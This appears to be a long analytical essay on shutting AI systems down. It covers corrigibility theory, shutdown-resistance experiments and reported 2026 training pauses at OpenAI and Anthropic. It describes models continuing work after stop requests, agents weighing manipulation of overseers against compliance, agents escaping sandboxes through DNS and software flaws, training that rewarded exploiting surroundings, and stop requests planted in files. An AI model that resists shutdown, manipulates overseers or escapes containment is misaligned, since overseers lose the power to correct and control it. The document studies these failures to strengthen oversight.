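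The off-switch game is difficult to use as a safety plan because the robot has to aim at the human's good and remain unsure what that is. People would most want to stop a robot that is certain and wrong, but a robot that is certain has a reason to let a human decide only if that human never errs.

### When the human and the agent know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the robot can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human whose interests it fully shares.

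In their example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code for the job works on only one version, and only the agent knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
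| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Her decisions give an average payoff of 1 across the two versions.

The agent can do better by running the older code at once and waiting for the overseer's approval only when it has the newer code. The older code earns 3 or −1, and the newer code earns 5 on version 2.0 and nothing on version 1.0, where she still refuses. The average rises to 7/4, and no other arrangement does as well. An overseer who insisted on approving everything would give up 3/4 on average to guarantee that nothing runs without her approval. She might think that worthwhile, since she can't easily tell from the outside whether an agent that bypasses her is helpful or harmful.

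The agent could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then approve exactly the two good combinations, and always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided the agent can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the human more information or allowing a limited amount of communication makes the best agent wait less often.

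The analysis depends on the agent and the human having exactly the same interests. It also considers only one decision and assumes that asking her is no burden, but hundreds of check-ins a day would burden a busy person.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley described the shutdown problem as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems suggest that these requirements are hard to satisfy together.

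The first theorem, as Thorstad lays it out, concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Most of the assumptions are standard ones about rational choice, such as that preferences are transitive and that a higher chance of a preferred outcome is better. The least standard is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

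Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and that the button has a one in two chance of being pressed. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 to the agent. If tampering cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, tampering is worth 9.4, so the agent would give up as much as 2.4 in value to tamper. Thornley also argues that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

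Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof but thinks it ignores the effect of asking the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to obey and does. An artificial agent might likewise have no wish to be shut down but still prefer obeying a request to evading it. The request is also evidence, because people who urgently want to shut an agent down may have seen a danger it has missed. Thornley answers that training an agent to dislike tampering would be difficult. Thorstad seems right that the theorem doesn't show that agents will defy an explicit request. But an overseer who relies on his argument needs the agent to care about her requests, and has to check that it does.

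Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one outcome to another only if both involve running for the same length of time. For example, it would rather collect three coins than one in a short run, and six than five in a long run, but it has no preference between any short run and any long one.

A gap in preferences is different from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between three coins in a short run and five in a long one, it would prefer six in the long run to three in the short one, and would have a reason to make its run longer. An agent with a preference gap would still have no preference after the extra coin was added, so the theorem gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press.

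Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this pattern in small grid worlds. They scored how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible run lengths *l* with the formula

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*).

With two possible run lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1 for neutrality, and one that always picks the longer run scores 0. A separate score compares the number of coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. The training removes the agent's preference for longer runs, but a neutral agent still takes the longer run half the time.

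Thorstad sees lost performance as the drawback. If a longer run would let the agent collect a thousand coins instead of one, a neutral agent still chooses the longer run only half the time, and the second score doesn't measure this loss. That is a serious handicap for an agent meant to decide for itself how long a job needs. The loss should be smaller where people set the length of a run, since the agent then only has to use the time well. The proposal assumes that a company would give up this much performance even if its rivals didn't, which is doubtful.

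### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's interest in its task and rank the stop command above it. Adding a bonus for obeying to the value of the task would be simpler, but however large the bonus, the agent would disobey when finishing a task was worth more. For example, if obeying is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 150, the agent finishes the task.

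They therefore make the difference infinitely large. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the command, and considers the task only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. The priority has to depend on the command, because an agent with a fixed preference for being off would shut itself down without being told. If the human says "shut down", being off ranks first, and if she says "stay on", being on does.

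*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks obeying commands and preserving access to the switch above the task. It also shows that an agent can accept correction without benefiting people overall, or the reverse. A perfectly obedient agent may do harmful work until somebody stops it.

The weak point is the step from the mathematics to a trained model. Benavoli and colleagues admit that the ranking is hard to learn from preference data, which developers commonly use to teach language models what people want. A finite set of human choices can show that obeying matters a great deal, but it can hardly show that no task could ever outweigh it.

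Even if training succeeded, giving the command to stop absolute priority would make the other conditions more important. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records would stop there, however much that damaged the records. It would also stop for anyone who could forge the command.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer makes being shut down the agent's main goal. If the agent fails to get itself shut down, its second goal is to be helpful.

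The agent runs inside two enclosures. Developers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would be enough to escape it. They place a button between the two that shuts the agent down. If they worry about an agent getting unrestricted access to the web, for example, they can set up a public web page that opens the inner enclosure when anybody visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier than manipulating a person. An agent too weak to get out does its work, while a dangerously capable one gets out and uses the button to shut itself down.

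This is an attractive answer to Wiener's worry that people may not know when to turn a machine off, because the agent itself recognises when it should be stopped. The agent also aims to set off the tripwire, whereas ordinary tripwires have to catch an agent that may be trying to avoid them.

Conitzer proves informally that people would never create a dangerous AI if four things held, for every dangerous level of capability:

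- some lower level is already enough to escape the inner enclosure;
- developers try an AI between the two levels, and finish evaluating it, before building anything stronger;
- that AI does escape and press the button at once;
- people then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability. The third might fail if the agent decided to finish its other work before leaving, or rearranged the world to make sure it stayed off. The last is the hardest to believe, because a company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure and try again. Conitzer expects this and warns that giving in would make the safeguard pointless.

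An agent might also fail to escape for years before succeeding, and by then people might have come to depend on it. They could perhaps go back to an earlier model, but whatever change in the world let the newer one escape might let the older one escape too.

### Managing the people who hold the switch

The discussion so far has mostly concerned agents that could tamper with an off switch. Clark considers agents that influence the people who control it. His paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, so its argument has had little time to attract criticism. It deserves attention mainly because it covers goals that sound safe.

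Clark defines people's effective veto as their capacity to intervene multiplied by their willingness to do so. A switch that works but that nobody will ever press gives them no effective veto. An agent can respond to a veto in four ways:

- **Compliance:** it accepts the risk that people will stop it.
- **Indispensability:** it becomes so useful that they are reluctant to.
- **Influence:** it changes their reasons for intervening, by negotiation or by manipulation.
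- **Removal:** it takes away their capacity to intervene.

The second and third leave the switch in perfect order. Which response pays best depends on the costs. Let *d* be the loss the agent expects from being overridden if it simply complies. Any other response succeeds with probability *q* and then recovers an amount Δ of that loss. It costs *c* to attempt. With probability *p* it provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, with a loss of *d*′. The gain over complying is

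*q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*).

As an invented example, suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of being overridden and would lose 50 if it were, so its expected loss, *d*, is 5. Trying to influence its overseers uses up 0.5 and has a 40 per cent chance of recovering 3, but if they catch it, the agent loses 60 instead of *d*. Trying leaves the agent about 2 worse off on average if the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, but 0.15 better off if the chance is 1 per cent. Overseers who are good at noticing manipulation and respond firmly can therefore make compliance the better choice, even for an agent that doesn't value their oversight.

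The same calculation usually counts against removing people. They supply the agent's power, hardware and repairs, so it may lose more by getting rid of them than it would gain by escaping the veto. A goal of human welfare rules out removing humanity altogether, because nobody would be left to benefit, but it doesn't rule out managing the overseers.

Clark attributes this to how few people hold the veto compared with how many people's welfare counts. If 1,000 overseers control a system that serves 8 billion people, they make up one person in 8 million. An agent that simply adds up everybody's welfare could ignore the overseers' welfare with almost no effect on the total. If it believes the overseers might wrongly interrupt its good work, the benefit of manipulating them can seem to outweigh the harm to them. Clark accepts that the argument fails if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright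 or counts unaccountable rule as a loss to everybody who lives under it.

An overseer may also have good reasons to intervene less, such as having watched an agent behave well for a year. Clark distinguishes earned trust from capture by asking why she became less willing to intervene. An overseer whose trust was earned still sees accurately what the agent does, whereas a captured one has had her information, her options or her ability to act with others degraded by the agent. Her record of interventions could look the same in both cases.

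Clark restricts the argument to agents that regard their goals as settled, meaning they see no corrective value in being overridden. This excludes the robot in the off-switch game, which learns from the human's decision. It also excludes agents that are sure of their goals but expect to make mistakes that overseers would catch, and agents with Thornley's incomplete preferences. Whether real systems are settled in this sense is contested and partly untested. This is the argument's weakest point, because a sensible agent that knows it makes mistakes should see some value in being corrected. Clark acknowledges that the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict how strongly an agent will act on it.

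### Experiments with language models

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

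The researchers had not yet told the models to allow the shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user, even though the developer's instructions usually take precedence.

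Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Much of the original result may therefore reflect confusion about which instruction took priority. But people who need to stop a system in a hurry may not word their instructions clearly.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. They cut off recordings of agents and developers at work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding assistants. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each source, with six kinds of request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000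 trials.

A stop request in the middle of a task could be an attack, and developers want agents to ignore instructions from strangers. The researchers therefore let the models check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. They counted a model as failing to comply if it refused, postponed the stop or carried on working. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

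They also ran a smaller set of trials without the signature check. In a third set, again without the check, they hid a stop request in a file or database result that the model read during its task. A model that stopped there had obeyed somebody with no authority. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
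|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models most willing to stop for their operator were often the easiest for a stranger to stop. Gemini obeyed most genuine requests and most planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly every planted request but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench. So apparent resistance can be reasonable suspicion, and people can remove much of it by building a channel that the agent can verify. An overseer with only the power to stop can't order the design work this requires.

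Some refusals had little to do with suspicion. On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. The researchers had another model sort the stated reasons, and on Terminal-Bench it found that models expressed doubts about the request in 39 per cent of the failures and put the task first in 22 per cent. Kimi received a budget warning that included an instruction to stop immediately, and took it as a reason to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

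The figures may overstate resistance, because nearly a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat came from models that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. But most failures on the two benchmarks involved no open refusal. The model just issued its next command, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

*AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios where an agent might act harmfully against the organisation it works for. Scenarios that threatened the agent's continued existence or its goals tended to produce more misconduct than other threats, though the comparison is tentative because there were so few scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 per cent of cases under the full set of pressures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did.

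### What contrived tests can show

An experiment of this kind can show that a model sometimes continues after a clear request to stop, but it is harder to infer how often this would happen in ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues chose the six requests and when to insert them, and a different mixture would have given a different average. Qwen's failure rate on SWE-chat was 6.1 per cent overall but 18.2 per cent for the plainest request, which simply told it to stop. All the tasks involved software, and Thorstad notes that the maths experiment involved no serious harm. A model that keeps working on a maths problem after being told to stop may still stop if people tell it that lives are at risk.

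Even a low rate can matter when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 agents, roughly the number in OpenAI's July test, ignored a stop request 0.3 per cent of the time, on average three or four would carry on. An operator would need some way to cut those off without their cooperation. The trials didn't test that, because the researchers blocked every command the models proposed and recorded only their replies.

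Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of real use. They therefore judged the SWE-chat tests to be about as natural as real use, but their scores can't establish whether the tested models recognised a test.

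The trials also gave each model its goal in the instructions, so they provide little evidence about goals a model might have picked up in training. Every trial began with the request already sent. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one, as Clark fears, would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues suggest that in later tests the agent should be able to influence whether and when the request arrives.

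## What happened when developers paused training in 2026

Before each shutdown trial began, someone had already decided to stop the model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to make that decision several times in the middle of expensive work. Both companies had the power to originate as well as to stop, and they used their pauses to repair the systems that had failed. Their experience therefore gives some idea of how much stopping would have achieved without the repairs.

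### The July incident and the August pause

The first halts followed an accident in an OpenAI test. In July 2026, agents in an evaluation of hacking skill escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the research model as the primary driver. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

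In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Unlike deletion, these steps are reversible. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

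A second worry arose on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its published safety policy calls Critical. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the policy, OpenAI had to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. No government ordered the slowdown, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

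On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Customer product work, other research, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

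The two-week pause seems to have ended before the public heard about it. OpenAI didn't give the exact dates in either post, or put a figure on what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research." It did say that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI required smaller runs and tests to validate its safeguards and provide more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It didn't publish what results would be good enough. OpenAI ran the tests and decided that it had passed.

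During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky jobs from the internet and from one another, extended its monitoring and changed how it trained its models. It also built a test based on the July incident, with tasks so hard that attacking the surrounding systems was the easier way to score. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself.

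### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

OpenAI also wrote a new procedure for stopping. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems that examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting something. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

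Without a deadline, an engineer who only suspects a problem has good reason to keep investigating before she interrupts an expensive run, and the harm may continue while she does. Under the rule, still being unsure after half an hour is a reason to pause. This shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to continue, as a licence requirement does, but staff still have to act to stop the run. If three teams disagree, or each assumes that another is dealing with the alert, the run continues.

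The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers any use of the model with tools. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some runs with tools unmonitored.

### The September pause

About a month after OpenAI published the rule, a research model in training got around the company's internet restrictions. This happened on 20 September, according to OpenAI's own report, as relayed in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also said that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September too. A wire story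 carried by NDTV mistakenly dates the incident to 2 September, probably because it left the zero off "20".

Reports also differ about the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* notes that OpenAI disclosed its investigation of those incidents only hours before it announced the pause. That timing may explain why KQED connected them. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out that OpenAI's report ties the pause to the incident of 20 September.

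The agent had been trying to identify a person from a set of clues. It was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used that gap to question a public chatbot. The chatbot's first answer was that the capital of France is Paris. The agent then sent 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from its task.

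OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it about three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped," as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, as seems likely because an agent had reached the internet, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

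The overseers recognised the problem quickly and had both the authority and the ability to stop the run, but it continued for most of an afternoon. Perhaps some of them assumed that, because it was still running, somebody had cleared it.

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal work in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models continued as normal. OpenAI would restart the paused work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses.

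The second condition turned out to matter more. OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and faulty settings in services it ran, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. If OpenAI had restarted as soon as it fixed the DNS filter, those other routes would have stayed open.

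Some of the repairs depended on other people. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February without knowing it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

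When training resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". The company said its red-teaming had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

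### A switch that works in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, which the company introduced in November. Every job receives an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with the system that the number is still valid. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring program cancels its number, and the job stops getting output within 35 seconds.

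Earlier stops could depend on the code of the individual experiment. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI considers that code unsuitable for critical protections because it is scattered across many teams and changes often. Control Room also refuses every request if it breaks down, so models stop by default.

Control Room is close to Schneider's monitor because it can refuse a job's next step no matter what the job has done so far. It also has a similar limit, since it controls only the machines connected to it.

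CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or program has decided to stop. It adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures on how often it has used it. In September, deciding may have taken a good part of the two and a half hours. Control Room would not have shortened that discussion, though a working automatic stop might have made it unnecessary.

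### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The evidence for this is thinner, since it comes from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets repeated. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) says the new model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

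Weeks earlier, OpenAI had named staying within authorised scope as one of Astra's strengths and called Astra its most aligned model to date. If the report is right, the improvement did not carry over to the next model, even though OpenAI had made both and knew what had worked. A developer may have to repeat its repairs and tests each time it trains a new model.

As a stop, though, this one was easy, because customers could go on using the existing Astra.

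### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic said at first, in mid-August, that its most capable models would not require a general pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. But it was already investigating incidents of its own. It had reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems because an evaluation partner had set up the network isolation incorrectly.

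Anthropic's response, which it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was narrower than OpenAI's. It halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated surroundings in which a model practises). Qianlong reports that the company also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

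Developers run evaluations to learn how dangerous a model is, so halting them removed one risk but left less evidence about others. A short halt is probably worth it when the tests themselves are causing break-ins. If the halt went on for long while training continued, Anthropic would know less and less about the models it was building.

Anthropic's largest announced delay came later and did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to meet a higher standard of safety. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

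Anthropic has used the time for repairs, much as OpenAI did. Dozens of engineers who had been making its models more capable moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. In the stolen-weights example, such protection could have made a ban on further training unnecessary.

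Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets any new frontier model help build later ones. This pause begins even if nobody has spotted a danger, which avoids the trouble OpenAI had in September. But two weeks is little time to find a fault that testing missed, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

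### What an outsider could have achieved

If a regulator's only power over OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had been to halt its training, some of the five conditions would have favoured the regulator. Training took place on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the regulator would have had a step to block. The default outcome was also much better than in the Fable 5 case, because OpenAI could stop training its next models without taking the current ones away from hospitals or anyone else. A mistaken order would still have cost OpenAI a good deal of money and delayed useful products.

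Recognising problems in time would have been much harder. The public learned of the September incident five days after it happened, and of the August pause when it was apparently over. Since July, OpenAI has been searching its records for other unauthorised activity, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. A regulator that relied on announcements would have missed the moments when a stop could have prevented something.

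A regulator would also have had to decide how much to stop. OpenAI could examine each job and restart the safe ones, and it moved safety research into the new secure environments first. A regulator that could not tell safe jobs from dangerous ones would have had to block them all. A complete ban on running the most capable models as agents would also have prevented the red-teaming that found the other routes to the internet. The regulator could have exempted such tests, but only if it knew they were worth exempting.

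A stop also does not change what a model has already learned. OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the July incident. Axios describes one training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. If a developer halts such a run and later resumes it from the last checkpoint, the habit is still in the weights and training still rewards it.

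The September case was different because the reward already penalised what the agent did. As in the Pong experiment, a penalty alone was not enough. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and instead to begin a new run with additional measures. A regulator could have kept the old run stopped but could not have designed the new one.

The regulator would have depended on OpenAI for all of these repairs. The halt would have given the company a strong reason to make them, but once it said it had finished, someone would have had to judge whether the repairs worked.

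The outsiders best placed to judge were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. After the July incident, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, according to Semafor. They depended on OpenAI for every visit, and the company had originally planned to give them two days. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes METR's explanation that OpenAI invited them back twice because the earlier data had limitations.

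On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

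These reviewers could inspect but could not stop anything, which is the reverse of the imagined regulator's position. A body with both powers could have refused to let training resume until it had tested the repairs itself. Testing a repair requires access, time and considerable skill, but it does not require the tester to choose what the developer builds. So in 2026 the regulator would have most needed the right to inspect. It could have left OpenAI the power to originate, since OpenAI had the engineers and good reason to use them.

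An outside check might have been useful even though OpenAI was willing to stop. On 28 August the company restarted its largest run on the basis that its new safety and security requirements, including tighter control of network access, were in place. Twenty-three days later, an agent got through a gap in the network restrictions of one of its training environments. OpenAI had presumably believed that the controls worked. An outside inspector might also have missed the gap, but would not have had a launch date to meet.

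### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before starting a frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to carry out under stated conditions. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. The developer has to set out what could go wrong, what is supposed to prevent it, and which assumptions the argument depends on.

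OpenAI's safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, but this did little good while the run kept going. A fuller safety case would also have stated the assumption that an alert would lead to a prompt stop, and supported it with evidence from a drill.

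Writing the assumptions down makes it easier to decide when to stop and how widely. Once OpenAI knew that an agent could get around the network restrictions, it had reason to doubt any other run that relied on them, even if nothing had gone wrong in it. A failed assumption is a much clearer reason to stop than a general feeling that models are becoming dangerous. It also suggests that the developer should resume only after replacing or repairing that assumption and showing that the argument works again.

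If a run needs an approved safety case before it may start, inaction blocks it, as it would under a licence requirement. According to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case by November for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

If a developer approves its own safety cases, outsiders still have to rely on its judgement. An independent body whose approval was required would in effect be licensing training runs, and it could reject a weak argument without having to write a better one. It would need more than the written safety case, though. A careful reader of OpenAI's September safety case could have seen that it depended entirely on keeping the model off the internet, but finding out that the model could get online anyway required testing the network.

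## Why stops go unused, come too late or do harm

In September 2026 OpenAI's staff had an alert, the authority to act on it and a way to stop the run, yet the run continued for more than two hours. People in other fields also leave working stops unused, sometimes with good reason, because stopping can do harm. Hesitation can undermine the fifth condition, an overseer who will act, and harm from stopping can undermine the third, an acceptable default outcome.

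### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens when an AI system causes harm, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules, which he fixed before the coding began. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, using the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

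In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Companies made 76 of the 241 stops themselves, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 came from cut-offs built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

These figures depend on what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he does not count this as a stop. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases seem much alike, and he would have counted more stops under a looser definition.

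In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if somebody had first supplied the missing legal authority or technology. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics documented its errors, and no institution had the job of suspending it. Technology was missing when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, because its cameras didn't distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky.

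The answer varied greatly with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share with legal authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, such as fraud | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. But 23 of those 30 involved self-driving cars or patrol robots, which Perez counts as agentic. Only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

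### How far to trust the incident figures

The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably omits cases where an engineer notices a fault and switches a system off before it hurts anyone. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a dangerous system will go unstopped.

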